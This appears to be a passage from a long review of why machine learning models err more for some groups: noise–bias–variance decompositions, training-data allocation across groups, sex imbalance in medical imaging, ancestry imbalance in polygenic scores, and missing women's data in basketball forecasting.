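Unstable predictions therefore raise the error rate most where the outcome is nearly certain. If a fifth of models depart from the best possible prediction, the error rate rises by 18 percentage points when the noise is 0.05, but by only 2 points when it is 0.45. Two groups with equally unstable predictions can have a gap in error rates for this reason alone, so such a gap does not divide into noise, bias and variance as neatly as a gap in squared error does.

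### Two equal gaps that need different remedies

Two invented hospitals each predict length of stay for groups A and B, and score the predictions by squared error.

| | Noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both hospitals | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Group B, northern hospital | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Group B, southern hospital | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

An evaluation by group shows a gap of 4 at both hospitals. Suppose each hospital then quadruples its number of rows from group B, and this cuts B's variance to a quarter. In the north, B's variance drops from 5 to 1.25 and the gap shrinks to 0.25. In the south, B's variance drops from 1 to 0.25 and the gap shrinks only to 3.25.

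The southern hospital would do better to find out what it fails to record about group B. If a new column recording whether a patient lives alone halved B's noise and left A's unchanged, the gap would disappear. The same column would help little in the north and could add to B's variance there, because the model would have more to learn from the same few rows.

Differences in noise, bias and variance can also cancel out. If group B had a noise of 1, a statistical bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its expected error would be 6, the same as A's. The hospital would see no gap, even though B's variance is high because the model has too few examples from B. Collecting more of them would bring B's expected error below A's.

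### Why unequal noise rules out equal errors

Chen and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that when groups have different amounts of noise, a model can have equal expected errors across them only if it has more information, or has more statistical bias or variance than the best possible model.

The best possible model makes the best possible prediction whatever the training set, so it has no statistical bias and no variance. Its error gap between the groups therefore equals the difference in noise, which is not zero. Any model with equal errors must offset that difference with statistical bias or variance. With squared error, neither of these can be negative, so the extra error must be in the group with less noise.

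In the blood pressure example from the previous section, the lowest possible error rate was 8.5% in group A and 22.5% in group B, so equal error rates require raising A's to at least 22.5%. Reversing about 17% of A's predictions at random would raise it to that level. Chen and colleagues count such randomisation as added variance, and consider it unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

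The proposition is easy to misread when the measure is the false negative rate. A model that flags everyone has no false negatives, so the groups' rates are equal and neither has risen. But flagging everyone still counts as statistical bias in the decomposition, because it departs from the best possible predictions, and it produces false alarms.

The proposition also doesn't show that closing a gap always makes someone worse off, because it assumes the best possible model and real models usually fall short of that. At the northern hospital, noise was equal across groups, and more data nearly closed the gap without harming group A. Chen and colleagues would accept a trade-off between accuracy and equality only when a model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure further features.

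### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. On one of them, the Adult census data, they trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict who earned more than $50,000, without using sex as a feature. Its error rate was 8.5 percentage points (±6.9) lower for women than for men, partly because only about 10% of the women were high earners, against 30% of the men, so a model that predicted a low income for every woman would seldom be wrong. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the model missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men, though the intervals around those figures overlap.

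As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates, the shares of high earners the model missed, shrank by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that with unlimited data this gap would level off at about 4 points. False positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and they estimated that this gap would stay at about 8 points, so more rows of the same kind would barely change it.

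They then looked for places where a new feature might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs more finely could narrow the gap.

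The intensive care study used the clinical notes of 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital to predict which of them would die there. White patients were by far the largest group, but Hispanic patients had the lowest error and patients recorded as "Other" had the highest. Death rates did not explain the pattern, since Hispanic and Black patients had similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different errors.

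The differences were larger within some illnesses. Chen and colleagues sorted the notes into 50 topics by their vocabulary. For the cancer topic, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for "Other", with White patients at about 19% and Black patients at 25%. Larger training sets seemed unlikely to reduce these errors, so the researchers recommended adding new features, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history. The advice is sensible, but the range probably overstates the true differences, because cancer was among the five topics with the widest spread and only 832 patients in the whole data set were Hispanic.

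The book reviews are the clearest case of a gap that comes from too few examples. The models predicted a reader's star rating from the text of a review, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. Adding features lowered the error for both but did not narrow the gap. In a separate test with a simpler model, Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of books by men and increased the reviews of books by women from a tenth of that number to the same number. The error for female authors fell far below the error for male authors.

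They also extended each group's learning curve to unlimited data and estimated remaining errors of 0.0013 for female authors and 0.0011 for male authors, which they took as a sign that noise was not the cause. The conclusion may be right, but the figures are too low to take literally, because they would mean that a review's words determine its star rating almost perfectly. The researchers' own simulation also shows that such extrapolation is unreliable.

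### Estimating the noise

The main objection to the method is that it requires knowing how much of an error is noise, which is hard to estimate. In the income study, an estimate based on each person's nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar features, put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another, based on a statistical distance between high and low earners, put it between 0.1% and 4.0% for men and between 0.1% and 2.7% for women. Both suggest more noise for men, but their ranges do not overlap for either group, so they cannot both be right.

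Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to approach the truth as data grow without assumptions about the data. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested estimation methods on simulated data whose true noise they knew. Their target was for 95% of a method's errors to fall within a range of less than five percentage points. The best method, which used nearest neighbours, needed at least 1,000 examples of each outcome to meet it, and 2,500 with only four features. The intensive care study had 10,000 features, one for each common word, and only about 83 of its Asian patients died, which is too few to estimate that group's noise separately.

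One way around the problem is to ignore the features. If the true probability p of the outcome is known for each case, the noise is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. For example, three cases with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 give (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, studied estimating p by having several people label each case and taking the share who answer "yes". For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, they showed that this method would underestimate the noise by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

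But the labels have to reflect the same information that the model receives. For that image set, the estimated noise was higher than the error of an existing model, which is impossible for a correct estimate. This is probably because the people who supplied the 50 labels saw shrunken pictures, whereas the original labels probably reflected the full-size ones. Calibrated probabilities can also give a wrong estimate. If half the patients are certain to die and half are certain to live, a forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated, yet it implies a noise of 50% when the true noise is zero. Ushio and colleagues show that a standard recalibration method gives a sound estimate if the probabilities rank the cases correctly. That ranking is hard to check for many medical outcomes, because each patient's outcome is observed only once.

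Chen and colleagues reply instead that one often doesn't need to know the noise. Two models that use the same features have the same noise, so it cancels when one subtracts one model's gap from the other's. Suppose a straight-line model has a gap of 4 in squared error and a random forest has a gap of 1.5, with group B worse off in both. The difference of 2.5 must come from statistical bias and variance. If retraining shows that B's excess variance is 0.5 with the straight-line model and 1 with the forest, then the forest has reduced B's excess statistical bias by 3.

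This is enough to choose between two models, but not to decide whether it is worth collecting more examples or features to reduce the remaining gap of 1.5. The noise also cancels exactly only for squared error. For error rates, the noise is multiplied by 2q − 1, which depends on the model. Testing a new feature or extra examples in a small trial will often be more informative than estimating the noise.

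### Measuring the variance

Variance is easier to estimate, because a developer can imitate new training sets by resampling the old one. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models in this way and recorded how often two of them agreed about the same person. If B₁ of B models say yes and B₀ say no, the agreement is

1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

A split of 81 to 20 gives 0.68. An almost even split gives about 0.5, which means the person's prediction depends almost entirely on which model the developer happened to keep. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, nearly a quarter of the people tested had values close to 0.5, and the pattern was almost identical for the two racial groups.

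On the Adult data, predictions were less stable for men, even though men made up two thirds of the records. The larger group can therefore have the higher variance. Cooper and colleagues also found that, once they accounted for this instability, most standard data sets in fairness research were close to fair even without any method for reducing gaps. A gap in one trained model may be an accident of its training set. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) likewise criticizes audits of a single model because their confidence intervals cover chance in the test set but not in the training set.

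Some newer tools use the terms "bias" and "variance" differently. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for groups with unusual errors, much as Neher and Wolfson's unfairness tree does, and labels each finding as bias, variance or both. In *FairTree*, "bias" means that predictions for a group are too high or too low on average, and "variance" means that the errors are widely scattered. In simulations with 500 cases, the better of two versions correctly labelled 89% of the differences in bias and 83% of the differences in variance.

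That scatter includes noise. The test would label group B's problem at the southern hospital "variance", although more examples would hardly help. It could also apply that label when a model overestimates how long a group's young members stay and underestimates how long its old members stay by the same amount, although the problem there is statistical bias. Debelak interprets high variance as a failure to learn a group's features well, but the test cannot establish that.

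Another approach is to predict, before collecting more data, whether more examples from a group would help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) considers pre-trained neural networks, which convert an image or text into a list of numbers before making a prediction. It proves that if the lists for people with the same outcome are similar in both groups, retraining the network's last layer on a different mix of the two groups cannot change either group's accuracy much. A developer then has little reason to expect a better-balanced training set to close the gap.

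### Aleatoric and epistemic discrimination

The decomposition explains the gap of a given model. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) instead start from the data and ask how accurate any model could be while keeping its gap below a chosen limit. They borrow the terms from research on uncertainty, where "aleatoric" refers to chance and "epistemic" to a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric discrimination is the part that no method can remove with the given data. Epistemic discrimination comes from the choice of model and training method, and from not knowing the best fair model.

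To measure the two, they define a fairness frontier, the highest accuracy that any model could reach for each permitted gap, given unlimited examples and computing power. If the two groups in the blood pressure example are the same size, the best accuracy with no limit on the gap is 84.5%. If the error rates must be equal and the model may use group membership, both groups have an error of 22.5% and accuracy falls to 77.5%. This loss of 7 points is due to the data. If a real model with equal error rates reaches only 75%, the other 2.5 points are epistemic. A model that uses blood pressure but not group membership would do much worse, because it could equalise the errors only by being wrong about 40% of people.

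Calculating the frontier for real data is harder because it involves every possible model. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to eight numbers, which are the chances of each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. They then use a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s to exclude values that no model could achieve with the available features, which gives an upper bound on accuracy. On four data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, the best existing methods for reducing gaps came close to this bound.

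That finding is little evidence about groups with few examples, because the experiments treated each data set as if it were the whole population and trained and tested the models on the same records. This was a reasonable way to test the bound, but it removes the variance that affects small groups. The results do suggest that another new training method for these data sets would bring little benefit. Better data could bring more, because the frontier depends on the data. In an experiment described in the section on missing values, the frontier fell when the researchers erased features for one group.

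Aleatoric discrimination is therefore permanent only for a fixed set of features. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) argues that even uncertainty about an applicant that is irreducible at the time of a decision can become reducible as the system gathers data on similar applicants. This is true when the uncertainty comes from having seen few such applicants. But if some applicants with identical records repay their loans and others don't, more data will only help the bank estimate the repayment rate more precisely. The bank would need a new feature to predict which of them will repay.

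## Too few examples from one group

A hospital with the money to collect a thousand more patient records has to decide whose to collect. If they all come from the group with few examples, the variance of the model's predictions for that group should fall. How fast it falls, and whether records from other patients would help nearly as much, depends on how much the groups have in common. The hospital can estimate both from learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples.

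### A learning curve for each group

Rolf and colleagues propose a curve that contains two sample sizes. For a group g,

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group and n is the number from all groups together. The other letters are constants that a developer estimates from data, and σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The formula applies only once a group has some minimum number of examples.

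Only more examples from the group itself can reduce the first term of the error. Its size depends on σ², and the exponent p determines how quickly it shrinks. Doubling n_g halves the term if p is 1, but reduces it by only 29% if p is 0.5 and by 13% if p is 0.2. The second term shrinks with every new example, whichever group it comes from. The floor δ contains the noise and any statistical bias that remain however many examples there are.

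If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because each model learns only from its own group's examples. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model ignores it, σ is zero and examples from every group are equally useful.

Most cases lie somewhere in between, and Rolf and colleagues use a simple linear model to show why. Suppose that age and severity of illness lengthen a hospital stay by the same amount in groups A and B, but that patients in B stay two days longer at any given age and severity. The model is

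stay = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + c_g + random error,

where the x's are d features, the β's are slopes that both groups share, and c_g is an intercept, a starting value that differs by group. The random error has variance s².

Every patient's record helps to estimate the slopes, but only records from group B help to estimate B's intercept. If the slopes were already known, the best estimate of that intercept would be the average of what remains of B's stays after subtracting the effect of the features. An average of n_g independent errors has variance s²/n_g, and this is where the group-only term comes from. Estimating the d slopes adds about s²d/n, so in large samples

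error ≈ s² (1 + 1/n_g + d/n).

With s² = 4, ten features and 1,000 patients, 50 of them in group B, B's error is about 4 + 0.08 + 0.04. The middle term is the group-only part of the error, and for group A it is only 0.004. The gap is tiny because the model has to learn only one number specific to B. If all ten slopes also differed between the groups, the model would have to learn eleven numbers from B's 50 patients alone, and the group-only part of B's error would rise from 0.08 to about 1.1.

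### The allocation with the lowest average error

Suppose the budget fixes the total number of examples, n, and the developer can choose each group's allocation, α_g. The average error weights each group by its share of the population, γ_g. Only the first term of the learning curve depends on the allocation, so the developer has to minimise

Σ γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p),

where the allocations add up to 1. At the minimum, swapping an example from one group for an example from another cannot help, so one more example must reduce the average error by the same amount in every group. Differentiating shows that γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)) must then be equal across groups, which gives

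best α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1)),

with the sum running over all groups h.

If a minority is 10% of the population, with p = 1 and the same σ in both groups, its best allocation is √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25%. The table shows the group-specific part of the error for σ² = 1 and n = 1,000.

| Minority's allocation | Minority's error | Majority's error | Population average |
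|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 25% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy can do better by sampling more of the minority than its share of the population. With 100 examples from the minority and 900 from the majority, one more minority example reduces the average error nine times as much as one more majority example. The minority's error is still falling steeply as examples are added, which more than makes up for the group's small weight in the average. An even split closes the gap between the groups entirely, and in this example it does so without raising the average error above that of proportional sampling.

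Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When σ is the same for all groups, any group whose population share is no larger than one divided by the number of groups should make up at least as large a share of the training set as it does of the population. The best allocation does not depend on n, τ or q, as long as every group has the same p.

The best allocation depends on σ and p. In the example, the minority's best allocation rises to 40% if its σ² is four times the majority's, and falls to 14% if its σ² is a quarter of the majority's. With equal σ but a smaller p, it moves closer to the population share, to 19% for p = 0.5 and 14% for p = 0.2.

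### When the model has to compromise

The formula does not account for one model being used for groups that need different predictions. Suppose the intercepts in the hospital example differ by four days and the model cannot use group membership. It will fit a single intercept, the average of the two weighted by allocation. If the minority's allocation is 10%, its prediction is off by 3.6 days on average and the majority's by 0.4 days. The squares of these errors are 12.96 and 0.16, and a training set ten times as large with the same mix would not change them.

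Allocating 25% of the sample to the minority reduces its squared error to 9 and raises the majority's to 1. The population average rises from 1.44 to 1.8, whereas in the earlier example it fell. When a single model has to compromise between the groups, sampling in proportion to the population gives the lowest average error, and raising the minority's share further adds more to the majority's total error than it removes from the minority's. The developer can avoid this conflict by letting the model use group membership, but the model then has to learn the minority's intercept from few examples. Probably for this reason, adding group membership as a feature in some experiments by Rolf and colleagues made a group's error rise more sharply when its allocation was small.

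The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also argues that a small group won't necessarily get worse predictions from a clinical model if the relation between measurements and outcome is similar across groups. Where the relation differs, modern models are flexible enough to learn it for each group, but they often fail to because common training methods favour the majority.

### How well the curve fits real data

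Rolf and colleagues trained models on many subsets of five data sets and fitted a learning curve to the results, letting the exponents differ by group. One data set contains photographs of birds, horses, planes and cars, and the task was to predict whether the subject moves by air or by land.

| Data | Groups | Estimated p for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | animals; vehicles | 0.47; 0.54 |
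| Skin lesions | patients 55 and over; under 55 | 0.20; 0.13 |
| Book reviews | history; fantasy | 0.07; 0.02 |
| Online courses | students with at most secondary education; with more | 0.14; 0.07 |
| Incomes (Adult) | women; men | 0.02; 0.21 |

For the photographs, the estimate of τ was close to zero in both groups, so pictures of animals barely improved predictions about vehicles. That makes sense, since knowing that birds fly and horses don't is little help in telling a plane from a car. For skin lesions, images of younger patients barely improved predictions for older patients, but predictions for the younger group did improve with a larger total number of images. In the other three data sets, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from a given group.

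These estimates are too unstable to take literally. For the animal photographs, τ was about five billionths, with a standard deviation of 1.8 million. The estimated floor on average error was 0.41 stars for reviews of history books. For fantasy it was essentially zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Rolf and colleagues warn that many combinations of constants fit the results about equally well, and suggest comparing the formula with other types of curve. They still found the formula useful for choosing an allocation after a small pilot sample, in an experiment that a later section covers.

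The raw results are easier to rely on. The researchers kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100%. Overall error barely changed across the middle of the range, but the error for each group often changed considerably. Overall error rose sharply only at the extremes, for instance when fewer than 10% of the photographs showed animals or fewer than 20% of the skin lesions came from older patients. A developer can therefore often increase a badly served group's share with little loss of overall accuracy. Reweighting the examples during training (discussed in a later section) helped most when a group's share was very small, but it helped less than starting with a better mix.

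The skin lesion archive also contradicts an assumption behind the second term, that an example from anyone helps at least a little. The archive combines several studies, and one of them, SONIC, contains only benign lesions. Removing its 7,401 images from a training set of 16,965 improved predictions for the other studies, raising the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905.

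### When a group's share makes a difference

The authors of *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) ran into the same instability when they fitted the learning curve to chest X-rays.

For men and women, some of the estimated constants had standard deviations several times as large as the estimates themselves. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* attributes this to groups whose results hardly changed with their allocation, which left no curve to fit. The paper fits straight lines instead, which show only how much a group's accuracy changes as its allocation grows.

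The researchers took networks already trained on a random sample of each data set and continued training them on eleven mixes of two groups. The mixes ranged from 0% to 100% of one group in steps of 10%, with the total number of examples fixed. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data, including by sex, age and type of image. The slope of each line is the change in a group's accuracy as its share of the examples goes from 0% to 100%. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points (the largest in the detailed results is 0.129). The table gives some results from runs that retrained the whole network.

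| Data | How the examples were divided | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | source of the images | 12.9 points |
| Online comments | whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 points |
| Skin lesions | sex | 5.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | frontal or side view | 3.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 points |
| Chest X-rays | age | 0.9 points |
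| Chest X-rays | sex | 0.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | white or non-white | −0.3 points |

A random division of the skin lesions gave a slope of −1.0 points, so differences of that size mean little.

The proposed explanation is that a group's allocation matters when the network turns the two groups' examples into different lists of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for examples with the same outcome, using total variation distance. For each position in the list, they drew a histogram for each group, added up the absolute differences between the bars and halved the sum. They then averaged these distances over all positions. If one group's bars at a position are 50%, 30% and 20% and the other's are 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance there is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. Identical histograms have a distance of 0, and histograms with no overlap have a distance of 1.

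In one test, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Half the digits were red and half green. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and a network retrained only on red digits did about as well on green ones. But retraining only on digits below five sharply reduced accuracy on the higher digits, since learning that 3 is odd doesn't help the network classify 7. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours.

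The previous section's theorem about retraining the last layer puts a number on this. If the distance between the groups' lists is at most ε, then for any two mixes

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

This limit is loose. With ε = 0.10 and no change in overall accuracy, it allows a group's accuracy to change by 20 points, more than any slope in the experiments. The theorem also concerns the distance between whole lists, which can be larger than the average over separate positions that the researchers measured. The experiments provide better evidence, since groups further apart tended to have steeper slopes. That correlation was between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, though each data set had only about five to eleven ways of dividing the examples.

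Three more familiar explanations did worse. Neither a group's share of the original training data, nor its initial accuracy, nor how common the outcome was in it reliably predicted its slope. The last two correlated strongly with sensitivity in the online comments but not in the skin lesions.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers penalised a network for representing different X-ray views differently. The distance between the representations fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 1 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed useful information along with the difference between groups.

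The method could still help decide which imbalance to fix first. In two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, the distances were larger between types of image than between demographic groups. Balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by view or imaging procedure raised accuracy by two to three percentage points. But these models had already learned from more than a million images, so the experiments show that the mix in the last stage of training matters little for some groups, not that those groups could have been absent from the start.

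### Men and women in medical images

An earlier study of chest X-rays, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020), found that the sex of the patients in the training set mattered a good deal. The researchers trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each training set had 48,568 images, and each disease had the same number of images from men and women, so differences in how common the diseases were could not explain the results. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different patients.

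Networks trained only on chest X-rays of men did worse on women than networks trained only on those of women, and vice versa. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Raising that sex's share from half to all of the images made no significant difference. This fits a learning curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The same tendency appeared in CheXpert, a second public collection of chest X-rays, and with two other types of network.

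This result probably differs from the slope of 0.4 points for sex in the previous table largely because the networks had different earlier training. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a network trained on everyday photographs, so when their training set left out women, the network had no X-rays of women to learn from. The networks in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* had already learned from thousands of X-rays of both sexes. The two studies also used different image collections and different diseases.

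Even where the mix of groups in the training data affects performance, it may not explain the gap between groups. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) returned to the NIH and CheXpert images with training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. Some patients have more than a hundred images, so the researchers used only one per patient. They preferred images labelled with a disease, because software had extracted the labels from doctors' reports and often recorded "no finding" by mistake.

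For some diseases, the mix of men and women in the training data strongly affected how well the network did on each sex. But for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the network did better on men in the NIH images even when it had trained only on women. In CheXpert, the gap was reversed. A physical difference between men and women should have produced similar gaps in both collections.

Breast tissue, which can obscure part of the lungs, was one candidate for such a difference. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that it also makes some X-rays harder for human radiologists to read. Weng and colleagues tested the idea by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also tested networks trained on one collection with images from the other. Large gaps for pneumothorax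 appeared only in tests on NIH images, regardless of which collection was used for training. This suggests that the gaps came from something about the NIH test images or their labels, which a different training mix could not fix.

Treatment may be part of the explanation. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks did worse on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The networks had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. If drains are more common among men with pneumothorax in one collection and among women with it in another, the gap between the sexes could reverse.

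Images from another group are sometimes more useful for training than a group's own. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained networks to outline organs in abdominal CT scans from two collections. They trained on men only or women only, with equal numbers of scans, and scored how closely each outline overlapped with the reference. In one collection, training on women instead of men lowered the score for men's kidneys by about 6%. In the other, training on men instead of women raised the score for women's left kidneys by 1.25%.

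The second result would be weak evidence on its own, since the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few would look significant by chance. But across both collections, four organs and both sexes, the network trained on men had the higher overlap score in 15 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they share the same scans. Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more varied. In the first collection, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres in men and 69 in women, so the training data for a network trained on men would have included more varied kidney sizes.

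If one group is harder to predict, an even split may not be the best mix either. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues first tested this on simulated patients in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025). When they randomly flipped some of the women's training labels, the best mix contained more women, and the more labels they flipped, the more women it needed. The mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. This agrees with the allocation formula, which gives more examples to a group with a larger σ². More examples help here because they average out mistakes in the training labels. They would not help if the difficulty came from noise in the outcome itself, which is part of the floor δ.

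On real images, the best mix of men and women depended on the task. For detecting signs of lung disease in CheXpert, it was 40% men and 60% women. For recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, it was 80% men and 20% women. Compared with an even split, the 80/20 mix reduced the gap by 3.4 percentage points and slightly raised overall accuracy. Claucich and colleagues called a group harder if the network did worse on it after training on equal numbers. They acknowledge that the difference in performance might instead reflect how varied each group's images are, the factor that Čevora and colleagues suspected.

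### Genetic risk scores

Genetics has one of the largest known imbalances in training data. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease, or a trait such as height, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … ,

where x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is its estimated effect. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with the disease or trait.

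Most participants in these studies have European ancestry. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, warned that the scores were many times more accurate for people of European ancestry than for others. The published version, *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*, put the European share at about 79% of participants, compared with 16% of the world's population, and found that the non-European share of participants had stagnated or declined since late 2014.

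*Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports that Martin and colleagues compared the accuracy of polygenic scores across 17 traits, such as body measurements and blood tests, and found it was 2.5 times lower in East Asian populations and 4.9 times lower in African populations than in European ones. If a score explained 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans, a 4.9-fold reduction would leave about 2%. These figures are several years old and describe the scores of that time. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations*, which reviewed studies from 2008 to 2017, also found lower accuracy in African-ancestry samples. Of those studies, 67% included only people of European ancestry, and 3.8% were of African, Hispanic or Indigenous peoples.

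Genetic risk scores developed in Europeans often predict disease less accurately in other populations, partly because the scores often rely on markers instead of the variants that cause the disease. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a marker can stand in for a causal variant nearby. This association, called linkage disequilibrium, is stronger in some populations than in others. Suppose the correlation between a marker and a causal variant is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in another population. The marker then captures 81% (0.9²) of the variant's contribution in Europeans but only 16% (0.4²) in the other population.

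Variants also differ in how common they are between populations. If a fraction f of the copies of a gene in a population carry a variant with effect β, the variant contributes about 2f(1 − f)β² to the variation in the trait. That is 0.5β² when f is 50% and 0.095β² when f is 5%. A variant that explains a lot of the variation in Europeans may therefore explain little elsewhere. A study of Europeans can also easily miss a variant that is rare among them but important in another population.

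Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* that these two differences explain 70 to 80% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease* lists other possible causes, including differences in how strongly genes influence a trait. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* that accuracy declines gradually along a continuum of ancestry, so an average for "Europeans" or "Africans" hides differences within each group.

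More European participants would make the estimated effects more precise, but researchers need participants from other populations to learn how well a marker works there. There is some evidence that these participants are especially valuable. Martin and colleagues noted that studies of Hispanic and African American people had contributed more discoveries than European studies of similar size. It is less clear how best to combine data from several ancestries, and *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits* found that the best approach depends on the trait.

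The imbalance persisted in 2023. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* gives the European share of participants as 95.2% that February. Other published estimates are about 80% and 86%, so the rise from 79% may partly reflect different counting methods. All these figures are several times the European share of the world's population.

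## Features recorded for one group only: the women's basketball tournament

Collecting more rows does not help when nobody has recorded a feature for any member of a group. American college basketball is convenient for studying this problem because forecasters predict men's and women's games with the same methods but have fewer kinds of data on the women. Each spring the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) holds a knockout tournament for men and another for women, now with 68 teams each. Kaggle, a modelling-competition website, publishes data on past seasons and invites entrants to forecast both tournaments before they begin.

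Habib (2025), in *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning*, trained two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a Transformer, on Kaggle's data for men and women together. The networks compared two teams at a time. One feature was the difference between their seeds, the ranks that a committee gives teams before the tournament. Another was the difference between their Elo ratings, a measure of strength that comes from chess. Every team starts with 1,000 points, and the expected chance that team A beats team B is

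E = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

In Habib's version, A gains 100 × (1 − E) points if it wins and loses 100 × E if it loses. A team rated 1,200 has a 76% chance of beating a team rated 1,000, so it gains 24 points if it wins and loses 76 if it loses. A third feature, team quality, came from a regression on margins of victory that Habib fitted separately for each sex and season.

Elo ratings and team quality require only the results of past games, which Kaggle supplies for both sexes. But its files listed coaches only for men's teams, so coach win rate was a feature only for men's games. Habib warned that predictions for women's games "may be weaker or less nuanced" as a result, and suspected that the Transformer might overfit the smaller set of women's games.

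Habib did not test either suspicion, because every result in the paper combines the two tournaments. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Forecasting 50% for every game gives 0.25, and Habib's best network scored 0.159. Habib also retrained the networks without some of the features to find out which ones mattered.

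| Feature removed | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Seed difference | 0.005 |
| Box scores (shots, rebounds and so on) | 0.007 |
| Elo rating | 0.010 |
| Team quality | 0.011 |

Coach win rate is not on the list. The paper describes its impact only as "medium", compared with "moderate" for seeds and "high" for Elo ratings and team quality. If "medium" and "moderate" mean about the same, losing the coaching data would raise the Brier score by roughly 0.005, but this is a guess. The paper's figures also need some caution. For example, it gives two different sets of calibration errors for the same four networks.

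### What else is thinner for women

*March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, a guide by a silver medalist in that year's contest, shows that the women's files have gaps besides coaching.

| Kaggle's records | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 42 seasons | 29 seasons |
| Box scores used in the guide | from 2003 | from 2010 |
| Rankings by outside systems | 24 seasons | none |
| Coaches | 42 seasons | none |

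The women's data therefore lacks some columns and has fewer rows than the men's data. Of the 2,410 past tournament games in the guide's training data, 1,449 were men's and 961 were women's.

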